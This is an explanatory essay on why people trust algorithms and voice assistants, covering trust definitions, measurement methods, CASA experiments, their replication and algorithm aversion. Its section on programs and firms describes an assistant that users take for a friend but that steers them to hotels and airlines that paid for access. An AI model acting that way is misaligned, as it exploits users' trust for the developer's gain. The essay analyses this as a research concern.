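# Why people trust algorithms as they trust other people, and how personalised and voice assistants can exploit it

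## What trust is and how it is measured

A woman with hay fever asks her smart speaker which antihistamine to buy. A friendly voice names one brand and adds that it is unlikely to make her drowsy, and she orders it without reading further. She makes the decision herself, but she cannot check on the spot whether the answer is right or why the speaker named that brand.

Psychologists, economists, engineers and philosophers all study exchanges of this kind, mostly under the heading of trust in automation and more recently trust in AI. The speaker runs an *algorithmic decision aid*, software that advises a person on a decision the person still makes. A program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor is also a decision aid. The friendly voice is a humanlike cue, a design feature that encourages *anthropomorphism*, which means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something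 that is not human. If the software mentioned drowsiness because it had a record that she drives for a living, that was *personalisation*, meaning that an assistant adapts the content or style of its replies to the information it has about the user.

Whether she trusted the speaker depends on what the word covers, and researchers have used it for several different things.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

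The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Vulnerability distinguishes trust from predictability and from cooperation. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict his reaction, but they are unwilling to make themselves vulnerable by telling him. An employee may also cooperate smoothly with a colleague he distrusts, because he knows a manager would punish the colleague for cheating and so he has little at risk.

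Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to a party "perceived to act and react with volition". Whether a smart speaker meets this condition depends on how its owner perceives it, which is one of the things researchers now disagree about.

Engineers dropped this condition. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which could be a machine, will help a person achieve her goals when things are uncertain and she is vulnerable. They distinguished this attitude from *reliance*, which is acting on advice, whatever one feels about its source. The distinction matters for nearly every experiment in this field. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because engaging it takes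 more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The woman in the kitchen may likewise have acted because she was in a hurry, without much trusting the advice.

*Trustworthiness* is a property of the party being trusted. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) define a party as trustworthy if there are good reasons to trust it with a given task. *Calibration* is the match between how far people trust a source and how far it deserves their trust. People can trust too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills,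 some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See also describe a subtler failure, poor resolution, in which someone trusts good and bad systems about equally. That person may have the right level of trust on average and still be wrong about most of the systems.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting machines. *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, by Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, calls talk of trust in voice assistants "fundamentally misplaced". The usual argument is that trusting someone means counting on their motives and commitments, and a machine has neither, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a shelf. *Caveat usor* (2023) agrees that some forms of trust need a party with motives, but argues that another form does not. This is an unquestioning attitude, in which a person stops asking whether the thing is doing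 its job. People can take that attitude to software, and ordering a medicine without reading further looks much like it.

People may be willing to make themselves vulnerable to a machine even if it cannot deserve trust in the full moral sense, so the objection matters less for an empirical question than it first seems to. Manzini and colleagues note that many users know they are dealing with a machine and still experience the relationship as one of trust.

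### Ability, benevolence and integrity

What makes one party look trustworthy to another? Earlier writers had proposed as many as ten characteristics. Mayer and colleagues reduced them to three.

*Ability* is skill within a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. *Benevolence* is how much the other party seems to want to do the truster good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive", as when a mentor helps a protégé without obligation or reward. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough, since a party devoted to profit at all costs is also consistent. All three are matters of degree, and a party can have one without the others. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works can wreck a protégé's career. An able and honest manager who feels no attachment to an employee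 may use a mistake the employee confided in whatever way helps the firm.

Ability is the ground for trust that applies most easily to software. The assistant's information about antihistamines may be good or bad, and its record at setting kitchen timers is no evidence of which. Lee and See renamed ability *performance*. They renamed integrity *process*, meaning how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation, and benevolence *purpose*, meaning why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as intended.

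The translation works well for an autopilot, because its designer and the pilot both want the plane to land. It fits a shopping assistant much less well. The assistant's closest equivalent to integrity is ranking medicines by a rule the user would accept if she could see it, such as clinical evidence rather than the seller's margin. Benevolence is even harder to translate, because the software has no attachment to her and the company that made it has the profit motive that the original definition excludes. The company may serve its customers well because doing so is profitable, but the user is then relying on an overlap of interests. Mayer and colleagues treated a dependable overlap as grounds for cooperation *without* trust.

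### The program and the firm behind it

Manzini and colleagues of Google DeepMind and Google Research argue that users may trust an assistant, its developer, or both. In each case, the researchers say, users have expectations about competence and alignment, which here includes both benevolence and integrity.

Distinguishing trust in an assistant from trust in its developer separates two kinds of misplaced trust that can look the same to the user. A medical assistant tuned on forum posts in which laypeople discuss their symptoms may give convincing but unsafe advice, which its developer never intended. A user may also think of her assistant as something like a friend who books holidays to her taste, when it is designed to favour hotels and airlines that have paid for access to her. This assistant works as its developer intended, so making it more capable would not help her. *AI Alignment and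 Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) treats such cases as involving a triad of user, AI and developer. It cites Gabriel and Keeling's observation that the usual accounts of alignment tend to leave out systems that advance a developer's interests at the user's expense.

Trust in the firm may also depend on different things from trust in the program. The closest evidence comes from workplaces. In research that Lee and See cite, employees' trust in a supervisor depended on ability, integrity and benevolence, whereas their trust in the organisation depended on how much support and justice they perceived in it. By analogy, someone might trust a voice assistant but distrust the company that makes it, or the reverse.

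People can also have what philosophers call confidence. For example, a patient who knows nothing about a doctor's character can still expect decent treatment because licensing, professional duties and laws govern how doctors act. Manzini and colleagues warn that users who ask an assistant for medical advice may expect the same of it, as if it were bound by the same duties.

### Asking people

The simplest way to measure trust is a questionnaire. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) prints a typical one, in which participants rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, including "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system" and "The system has integrity". Researchers can run such a scale in a couple of minutes. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath and colleagues cut a twelve-item scale to three items, and scores on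 the short version still changed when the experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was. The scores also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

Intending to do something is still different from doing it, though, and the wording of the items can hide a change in who or what is being judged. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a scale whose items on competence and honesty concern the AI system itself. Its items on benevolence concern whether the system "was developed to act in my (or the users') best interest", which is a judgement about the maker. A respondent who thinks the program is harmless but the company is greedy has no obvious way to record both opinions, and a researcher who averages the items will not see the difference.

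A high trust score also does not show that the trust is deserved. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, stress that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

### Watching what people do with advice

Researchers can instead record behaviour. The crudest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that people accept. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) does not use it to measure trust, on the grounds that accepting a line of code is a behaviour and trust is an attitude.

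The rate of agreement with an assistant can mislead even as a measure of reliance. Suppose someone answers ten yes-or-no questions, sees the assistant's answers, and may then revise her own. She ends up agreeing with the assistant on nine, but she had given eight of those answers before she saw any advice. The nine matches overstate her reliance, because the advice changed only one answer. If the assistant was wrong on that question, she replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

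For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collect an answer both before and after the advice. Researchers can then measure how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the assistant was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the assistant was wrong. These rates come close to measuring calibration in practice. The experiments are weaker in who takes part and what is at stake. Twenty used novices, and seven used a simulated AI.

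Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move. The standard figure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first guesses 100, hears advice of 160, and settles on 130. She moved 30 out of a possible 60, so the weight she gave the advice is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had moved to 160.

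With this measure, experimenters can hold the advice fixed and change only its label. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. Some were told that the figure came from other people and some that it came from an algorithm. Both labels were true, because the "algorithm" was an average of earlier participants' guesses. The mean weight of advice was 0.30 under the human label and 0.45 under the algorithmic one. The human comparison is needed because a weight below 0.5 doesn't by itself show suspicion of machines. People discount nearly everybody's advice, usually moving 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards it, although averaging their own guess with that of a randomly chosen adviser, a weight of 0.5, is generally more accurate.

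Some of the formula's problems are arithmetical. If the advice equals the first guess, the denominator is zero and the trial is useless. This happened with 2.33 per cent of answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*. Some people also revise their answer past the advice, in about 6 per cent of cases according to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*. Researchers commonly cap the resulting values at 1.

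A more serious problem is that a mean can conceal a mixture of strategies, a warning that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats from Soll and Larrick. If seven people out of ten ignore the advice and three adopt it fully, the mean is 0.3, although nobody moved 30 per cent of the way. The score also doesn't measure whether people were right to move as far as they did. In the worked example, the person who moved to 130 scores 0.5 whether the true answer was 100, so that moving was a mistake, or 160, so that she moved too little. And because the score measures reliance, anyone who uses it as a measure of trust is making an inference.

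### Putting money at risk

Economists wanted a measure of trust that included vulnerability. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced the *trust game*, which became the standard measure. The first player receives $10 and may send any part of it to an anonymous second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player then decides how much, if any, to return.

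Suppose she sends $6 and keeps $4. The second player receives $18. If he returns $8, she finishes with $12 and he has $10, so both have gained. If he returns nothing, she has $4 and he has $18. A purely selfish second player would always keep everything, and a first player who foresaw this would send nothing. But when Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) ran a version with 7,236 people in six countries for *The determinants of trust*, first players sent 60 per cent of their money on average, and second players returned 34 per cent of what they had available.

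In the trust game, the amount sent is supposed to measure trust and the amount returned trustworthiness, but the amount sent also reflects generosity. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes an experiment by Cox in which some first players knew that the second player could not return any money. They still sent $3.63 on average, compared with $5.97 in the ordinary game, so well over half of what looks like trust might be kindness, or pleasure in seeing money triple. Kovacs and colleagues also found that giving in such a no-return game was the strongest correlate of sending in the trust game. Fear of betrayal distorts the measure in the opposite direction. Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that people demand better odds before they risk money on a person than on a lottery with the same payoffs.

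When the second player is a machine, it is no longer clear what the trust game measures. *Brain substrates explain differences in the adoption and degree of financial digitalization* uses a computer as the control condition because a random mechanism leaves no room for "trust, betrayal, or reciprocity". *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) takes the opposite view, that a person who acts on an AI's recommendation is investing time or money, and the AI "betrays" her if it fails or misleads. Part of the difference lies in the machines, since a language model is not a random-number generator. But a program has no use for the $18. When an assistant gives advice in the kitchen, any money the advice brings in goes to a company, which has no role in the ordinary trust game.

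Researchers also record bodily signs such as skin conductance and brain activity. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists these measures alongside questionnaires and behaviour. The results to expect from all these measures depend on which of two rival explanations is right. One is that people trust machines as they trust people, with the same social habits and bodily responses. The other is that trust in machines is a separate kind of trust, based on how well the machine performs.

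## The view that people trust machines as they trust people

The best-known argument that people trust machines as they trust people comes from Clifford Nass of Stanford University, who ran experiments in the early 1990s on how people treat computers. According to the theory he and his colleagues developed, *computers are social actors* (CASA), people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even though they know computers are machines. If that is right, a friendly voice that answers her question is enough for the woman with hay fever to respond to her smart speaker as she would to a helpful pharmacist, and so to trust it, even if she doesn't believe it cares about her.

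### How a few cues could set off social habits

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, trace these habits to evolution. For nearly all of the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people who responded to social behaviour at once, without checking its source, were almost never wrong. Computers use words, give instructions and take turns, which Reeves and Nass argue is close enough to human behaviour to trigger the same response.

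They tell of a congressional hearing on television violence where the entertainer Shari Lewis testified with her hand puppet, Lamb Chop. After the puppet had "spoken", a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop, and people in the room took a moment to laugh. The senator presumably knew that Lewis had supplied both opinions, but it was easier to carry on the conversation than to keep that in mind.

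Reeves and Nass claim that people treat computers as people even when they don't believe computers are human. They distinguish this from anthropomorphism, which they define as a mistaken belief that objects are human and which they think is rare. The theory is awkward to test because, if asked, people will sincerely deny treating computers as people. People can override the response, as a frightened viewer does by repeating that it's only a film, but Reeves and Nass say this takes effort and tends to fail when people are tired or busy.

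Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explain the effect more by habit. They borrow the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of mindlessness, in which a familiar cue triggers a routine and people stop noticing how the present case is different. For instance, someone who applies gender stereotypes to a computer is overusing categories learned from dealing with people. The evolutionary and habit explanations usually appear together, but the effect should be less lasting if it comes from habit, because people can pick up new habits in far less than thirty years, while human brains cannot evolve much in that time.

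The researchers took published findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and reran the experiments. They found that it took very little to get a social response. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), people who knew computers well still judged praise of a computer to be less valid when it came from that computer itself. They also treated different voices as if each belonged to a separate individual.

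### Politeness to a computer

People give kinder answers to a cook who asks how dinner was than to a neighbour who asks about the same dinner the next day. Their answers to the cook also vary less, since nearly everyone says the food was lovely. Reeves and Nass tested whether people would be as considerate to a computer.

The researchers invited 22 people to a laboratory for what they described as a tutoring session. All the participants used computers daily, and many wrote programs. Each sat alone at a computer with a black-and-white screen that displayed only text and buttons. The computer presented twenty facts about Americans, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asked after each one how much the participant already knew about it. Participants believed the computer used their answers to choose further facts, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order. They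 then took a test, and the computer displayed their results with a message praising the computer's tutoring.

In an experiment by Reeves and Nass, half the participants rated a computer they had just used by answering questions on that same computer. The other half answered the same questions on a second computer across the room. Participants who stayed at the first computer rated it higher on twenty of twenty-two adjectives, which included "accurate", "fair" and "friendly", and their ratings varied less. Reeves and Nass repeated the experiment with a paper questionnaire instead of the second computer, and later with human speech from a small loudspeaker instead of text. They found the same pattern each time, and people were no more polite to the computer when it used a voice than when it used text.

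When the researchers explained what they had predicted, every participant denied having changed an answer to be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass concluded that the response was unconscious. That conclusion is a little too convenient, since they could also have counted an admission of politeness as support for their theory. The difference in the ratings is evidence for the theory whether or not participants admitted to being polite.

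Politeness to the programmer, who is a real person, probably doesn't explain the participants' behaviour. None of them reported having thought about the programmer, and those who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both, so they had as much reason to spare the programmer's feelings at the second machine as at the first. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) told some participants that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the programmers, while keeping the interaction the same. Their work supported the view that people can respond to a computer as a source in its own right. For the shopper in the kitchen, this would mean that the speaker's pleasant manner can win her trust even if she doesn't think about the company that sells it.

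Being polite to a machine is not the same as trusting it. The participants risked nothing when they rated the tutor, and people can be polite to a salesman they do not believe. However, the experiment suggests that people may go easy on a machine when they answer questions about it on that same machine, which would make trust scores from such questionnaires too high.

### Returning a favour

In a follow-up, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) measured how much effort people would make for a computer. They gave 76 people two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information the participant needed. Half the participants got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In the second, participants could do as many colour comparisons on a screen as they liked, supposedly to help the computer build a palette that matched human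 perception. Half of them worked on the computer that had run their search, and half on a separate, identical one.

Among people who had received good help, those who stayed with the same computer spent 104 seconds on the task and completed 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who changed computers spent 60 seconds and completed 5.9. Those who stayed also got more comparisons right (4.47 against 3.19), but if these figures count the same comparisons, they got a smaller share right. The evidence that they worked more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they worked more carefully. Among people who had received poor help, those who stayed made more mistakes than those who changed computers, which Fogg and Nass interpret as retaliation.

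A good mood from getting good results doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because the people who changed computers had received good results too. The comfort of staying in one place doesn't explain it either, because staying had a different effect on people who had received poor help.

Reciprocity matters more for trust than politeness does, because trust between people often grows as they exchange favours. Performance alone can explain why someone would go back to a computer whose searches were good, but it less easily explains why she would then spend extra time on a tedious job for it with no benefit to herself. If people also reciprocate with assistants at home, an assistant that has been useful for a year may benefit from goodwill that has little to do with the quality of its next recommendation.

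Other experiments found more social rules that people apply to computers. Fogg and Nass report that people respond to flattery from a computer much as they do to flattery from a person. In *We and It*, a review of 118 experiments on how people deal with machines, Chugunova and Sele (2020) report that participants also preferred computers that the experimenters had arbitrarily labelled as their teammates. Participants also followed the customs of their own culture when they returned favours to computers.

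### Following other users

None of these experiments required people to trust a machine with something of their own. *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018) came closer. Its participants solved mazes against the clock for a reward, and could pay to use an algorithm that they knew gave imperfect help. Anyone who paid was therefore slightly vulnerable, because the fee might buy poor advice.

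Before participants chose, the researchers told some of them how accurate the algorithm was or how earlier participants had used it, and gave others no information. During the task, the researchers recorded bodily responses to infer each person's mental load and engagement with the maze.

People were more likely to adopt the algorithm when told that others had adopted it than when told how accurate it was. Hearing about other users was also associated with a lower mental load. People who adopted the algorithm after hearing about other users were more engaged and did better at the mazes than those who adopted it without any information. A low mental load therefore did not guarantee good performance. Alexander and colleagues suggest that people perform better when they have a reason to monitor the algorithm, which those who adopted it without information seem to have lacked.

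Psychologists call the influence of other users *social proof*. When people are unsure what to do, they treat what others have done as evidence of what is sensible, as when a tourist picks a crowded restaurant over the empty one next door. Trust formed this way is social because it rests on other people's behaviour, and the user need not have examined the machine at all. The finding that accuracy had less effect than social proof is hard to reconcile with the view that trust in machines depends only on performance, since accuracy is a direct measure of performance.

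But someone who follows the crowd is trusting *people* about a machine, which is different from trusting the machine as if it were a person. Shoppers who choose a dishwasher because it is popular do the same. Following the crowd may be a reasonable way to judge performance. A newcomer can't tell from an accuracy figure whether the help is worth the fee, but earlier participants who paid for it presumably thought it was.

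Alexander and colleagues describe only an algorithmic helper. Testing whether people come to trust algorithms and people by the same mechanism would also require a human helper who gave equally imperfect help for the same fee. Bodily measures can't replace this comparison because heart rate and the stress hormone cortisol also rise in non-social tasks, as Rubo and Neumann (2025) point out in *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* The maze study is good evidence that social information affects whether people adopt an algorithm, but it doesn't show whether they trust the algorithm as they would a person.

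### Human and robot partners in the trust game

*Trust in Humans and Robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2018) did include the human comparison. It used the trust game in its usual form, with a $10 stake. Of the 387 participants, mostly undergraduates, 85 sent money to another person and 71 sent it to a "robot", a computer program without a body. The other 73 first players faced the same robot, but any money it kept went to a person who made no decisions.

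The program set the robot's return by picking at random from the sums that people in the human version had sent back after receiving the same amount. The experimenters explained this rule to the participants and quizzed them on the instructions, so everyone knew how the robot worked and that it was not human.

First players sent an average of $6.01 to a person, $6.11 to the robot, and $6.18 to the robot that played on someone's behalf. The differences were far too small to be statistically significant. People put about as much money at risk with a machine as with a stranger, as one would expect if the CASA view is right.

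The result is hard to interpret, however, because the robot copied human returns. A player who cared only about the likely payout would have sent the same amount to the robot as to a person. Schniter and colleagues predicted equal sums, partly because the robot's returns also gave players information about how trustworthy other people were. Opposing motives may also have cancelled out. People seem to send some of the money in the ordinary game out of kindness, and that motive is missing when no person receives the robot's earnings. But a robot cannot betray anyone, so a player who dreads betrayal might send it more.

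Whether the partner was a human or a robot made more difference to participants' feelings than to the amounts they sent. After the game, participants rated how strongly they felt each of twenty emotions. Contentment rose with earnings and frustration fell, whoever the partner was. But participants felt guiltier the less money they had sent to another person, or to a robot whose winnings would benefit a person. When the robot played for nobody, the correlation between guilt and the amount sent was practically zero. Gratitude for a generous return and anger at a mean one were also more closely tied to the outcome when a human had made the decision.

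Schniter and colleagues suggest that gratitude would strengthen a partnership with a reliable person more than one with a reliable robot, while people might stay with an unreliable robot longer than with an unreliable person because the robot makes them less angry. The experiment couldn't test this because participants played only once. Wu and colleagues (2016) used a coin entrustment game, in which players decide how many coins to entrust to a partner, who may keep them. People cooperated at similar rates with supposed robots and supposed humans, but they grew to trust the robots more completely.

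In other comparisons, people are less social with machines than with each other. Chugunova and Sele conclude that people respond to machines socially, but with less emotion and less concern for social rules. In one experiment they describe, which used three economic games, people shared less with automated partners than with human ones and felt less guilty about exploiting them. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to impress an interviewer labelled as human than one labelled as a computer. *One size fits all?* measured social mindfulness, meaning small considerate choices such as leaving the next person something to choose from, and found that people were less considerate to robots. In brain studies, areas linked to mentalising, or working out what another party believes, wants or intends, are also less active when the partner is a machine.

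A defender of CASA can reply that people may follow the same social rules with machines, but less strictly. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but it is a much weaker claim than Reeves and Nass's "media equal real life", which these results contradict. It is also harder to refute, because nearly any trace of social behaviour towards a machine would confirm it.

Some experiments find equal behaviour, but many of them relied on deception. Rubo and Neumann discuss an analysis of 20 studies that compared responses to computer-controlled characters with responses to supposedly human-controlled ones. In 19 of the studies, the researchers misled participants, typically by telling them that a person was controlling a character when a computer was. Participants who saw through this knew that they were facing a computer in both conditions, so they would have behaved the same in each even if people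 treat humans and machines differently. Schniter and colleagues avoided this problem by using real people and telling everyone which partners were robots.

### Whether the effect has lasted

No one reported a direct repeat of the politeness experiment for almost thirty years. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, ran it with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts and the same twenty facts about American life. In the version she copied, which had ten people in each group, people gave the computer 5.6 when they rated it on the same machine and 4.5 when they rated it on another. Heyselaar's participants gave it 5.7 in both cases. Politeness would also predict less varied answers on the same machine, but she did not find this.

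Heyselaar chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so she could have missed a small one. But in the original study, the choice of machine accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in scores, and a sample of 132 would almost certainly have revealed an effect of that size. Most likely, the effect was either much smaller than Nass and his colleagues thought or has since faded.

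Heyselaar also suggests that, because people are now used to devices that share data over the internet, her participants may have assumed that the first computer would receive whatever they typed into the second, and so been polite on both. Her scores fit this explanation well, since both are close to the original study's polite 5.6 and well above its franker 4.5. But comparing scores across three decades and two countries is risky, and she did not ask participants what they had assumed. She also tested only one social rule, politeness, so her results can't show what has happened to reciprocity.

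Heyselaar prefers the explanation that people respond socially to emergent technology, meaning technology they have not yet got used to. In the early 1990s, people with "extensive" computer experience had mostly written documents and email, and a computer that taught them and then praised itself was a novelty. Heyselaar notes that later researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005, a lost robot in 2016 and the voice assistant Alexa, while others found none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. The pattern is suggestive, but a chatbot in 2003 was surely about as unfamiliar to most people as a talking navigation system was two years later. Unless researchers decide before an experiment which machines count as new, they can use novelty to explain almost any result.

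If familiarity does weaken the response, the evolutionary explanation is harder to defend, because brains adapted to prehistoric life should not change their response within a generation. Habit would explain the change better. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised theory in which experienced users develop separate habits for dealing with machines, which gradually replace the ones they learned with people. Such users might still trust a machine without thinking, but their trust would come from experience with machines.

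Defenders of CASA reply that a desktop quiz is a poor test because today's machines are far more social. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the early experiments typically involved single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, unlike chatbots that retain information about a user and adapt to it. This point is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the original findings of Nass and his colleagues, which drew attention because plain text on a screen was enough to produce social responses and adding a voice made no difference.

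The reply also fails to separate novelty from sociability, which lead to different forecasts. If people respond socially to chatbots because chatbots are new, the response should fade as they become ordinary, and Heyselaar thinks this could happen within a generation. She cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and, with each conversation, rated it less likeable and the relationship less intimate. There is less reason to expect the response to disappear if it occurs because chatbots hold fluent conversations.

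The evidence on language models is mixed so far. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites work by Lazebnik and colleagues, who found that people become less polite to an AI as a conversation goes on, and that their politeness fades faster than it does between people. Yet users still judge polite systems to be more trustworthy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which still treats CASA as a useful starting point, also cites research in which people trusted machines more when the machines followed social etiquette. When people take advice from a machine, its politeness probably matters more than theirs, so someone who speaks rudely to a voice assistant may still find its polite answer persuasive.

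## The view that trust in machines is separate and rests on performance

According to the main rival to CASA, people judge each other on character as well as skill, but judge machines mainly on whether they work. Patients often forgive a doctor's mistake if they think she is honest and was doing her best, but they don't make that allowance for a thermometer. On this view, the woman with hay fever trusts her smart speaker because she thinks its answers are usually right, and she would trust a blunter voice with the same record just as much.

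This view is sensible because many of the reasons for studying a person's character don't apply to software, which doesn't get tired or claim false expenses. A program's record should also be a better guide to its future behaviour than a person's, because a conventional program repeats a mistake whenever it gets the same input, while a person may have been distracted and can learn from the mistake. Li and colleagues note that early models of trust in automation focused on qualities such as reliability and predictability, and that researchers began to consider a system's apparent intentions as AI advanced. If trust in machines is separate, people who trust others easily need not trust machines easily, and Montag and colleagues (2023) found no association between the two tendencies.

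However, trust in machines could rest on performance without being separate from trust in people, because people might judge their colleagues by performance too. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in a simulated industrial process. Operators' trust was related to how they divided the work, in the same way for both kinds of partner but less strongly for human ones. That looks more like one kind of trust than two, with performance counting for more when the partner is a machine.

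### The expectation that machines are near perfect

Some researchers think people have a *perfect automation schema*, meaning that they start out expecting a machine to work almost flawlessly and consider it broken if it makes mistakes. This would make trust in machines fragile, because people learn much more from an error they don't expect.

Suppose a user is 95 per cent sure that a new device is sound. She thinks a sound device gives a wrong answer 1 time in 100 and a faulty one 30 times in 100. If its first answer is wrong, the probability that it is sound becomes:

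(0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30) ≈ 0.39

Now suppose she is equally sure that a human adviser is competent, but thinks competent people are wrong 20 times in 100 and incompetent ones 30 times. After the same mistake, she is still about 93 per cent sure he is competent, so she gives up on the device but keeps the human adviser.

These numbers are invented, but they show that a sharp loss of trust can be rational. If she expected too much of the device, however, she may abandon it for a person who makes more mistakes. Whether people hold machines to such a high standard is disputed. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that recent research has contradicted the earlier evidence that they do.

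### Losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that errors reduce trust in machines more than trust in people. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

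The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students along with the true results, another made its own predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the true result earned $1.

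The model wasn't very accurate, missing by 23 percentiles on average among people who saw both sets of predictions, but the participants missed by 27. People who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, and Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in all four studies that varied what people saw. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

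The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. It persisted even when the model had a bigger advantage, in two studies where people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across all five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study that difference could have been due to chance.

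Participants expected too much of both the model and themselves. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no predictions thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked six correctly. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about two. But they responded differently to the model's mistakes than to human ones. Participants thought that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which gives them a reason to forgive a person's error but not a model's.

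After watching the model, people were on average about as confident in its predictions as in the human ones, yet most bet on the human, which is hard to explain by performance alone. They seem to have wanted the machine to be clearly better before they would use it.

### Preferring an algorithm before seeing it err

Logg and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite. In several experiments, including the one with the photograph, people gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. When people forecast the chart positions of songs, the mean weight of advice was 0.37 under the algorithmic label and 0.21 under the human one. In a dating experiment, where they predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another, the figures were 0.38 and 0.26. The researchers also asked 119 academics to guess the result of the dating experiment. On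 average, the academics predicted that people would prefer human advice.

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the aversion studies, but did not let participants see anyone's predictions first. When asked whose estimate should determine their bonus, 88 per cent preferred the algorithm to another participant, and 66 per cent preferred it to themselves. Fewer chose the algorithm over themselves because people had more confidence in their own estimates than in a stranger's.

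The two sets of findings are compatible. Participants who preferred algorithms had not seen them make mistakes, and people in the aversion studies also preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any predictions. People seem to trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust when they see it make errors. This fits the view that people expect algorithms to perform well, but it also means that the first decision to trust one is based on reputation, since the user has no record of its performance.

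People also relied on the algorithm less than the word "appreciation" suggests. In a further experiment with 671 people, participants gave a weight of 0.34 to an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates and 0.24 to a single stranger. According to the researchers, the accurate weights were 1 and 0.5, so people undervalued the algorithm more than the stranger even though they preferred it. Seventy American national security professionals undervalued the algorithm even more than lay people did, largely ignoring advice from either source. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who received the algorithm's advice.

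These earlier findings concern simple forecasting tools that produced a number without an argument for it. Later reviews, which cover many more kinds of AI, don't find a general preference either way. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which depended heavily on context and was changing fast. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) explains the conflicting results with two conditions. According to MIT Sloan's summary of that research, which drew on more than 160 studies, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for individual treatment. The first condition is about performance, but the second is harder to fit into the view that trust rests on performance, because it suggests that people sometimes want an adviser to understand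 their particular case, however good its general record.

### When the adviser can argue back

Unlike a forecasting model, a chatbot can defend a wrong answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people still adjust to an adviser's track record when the adviser can talk.

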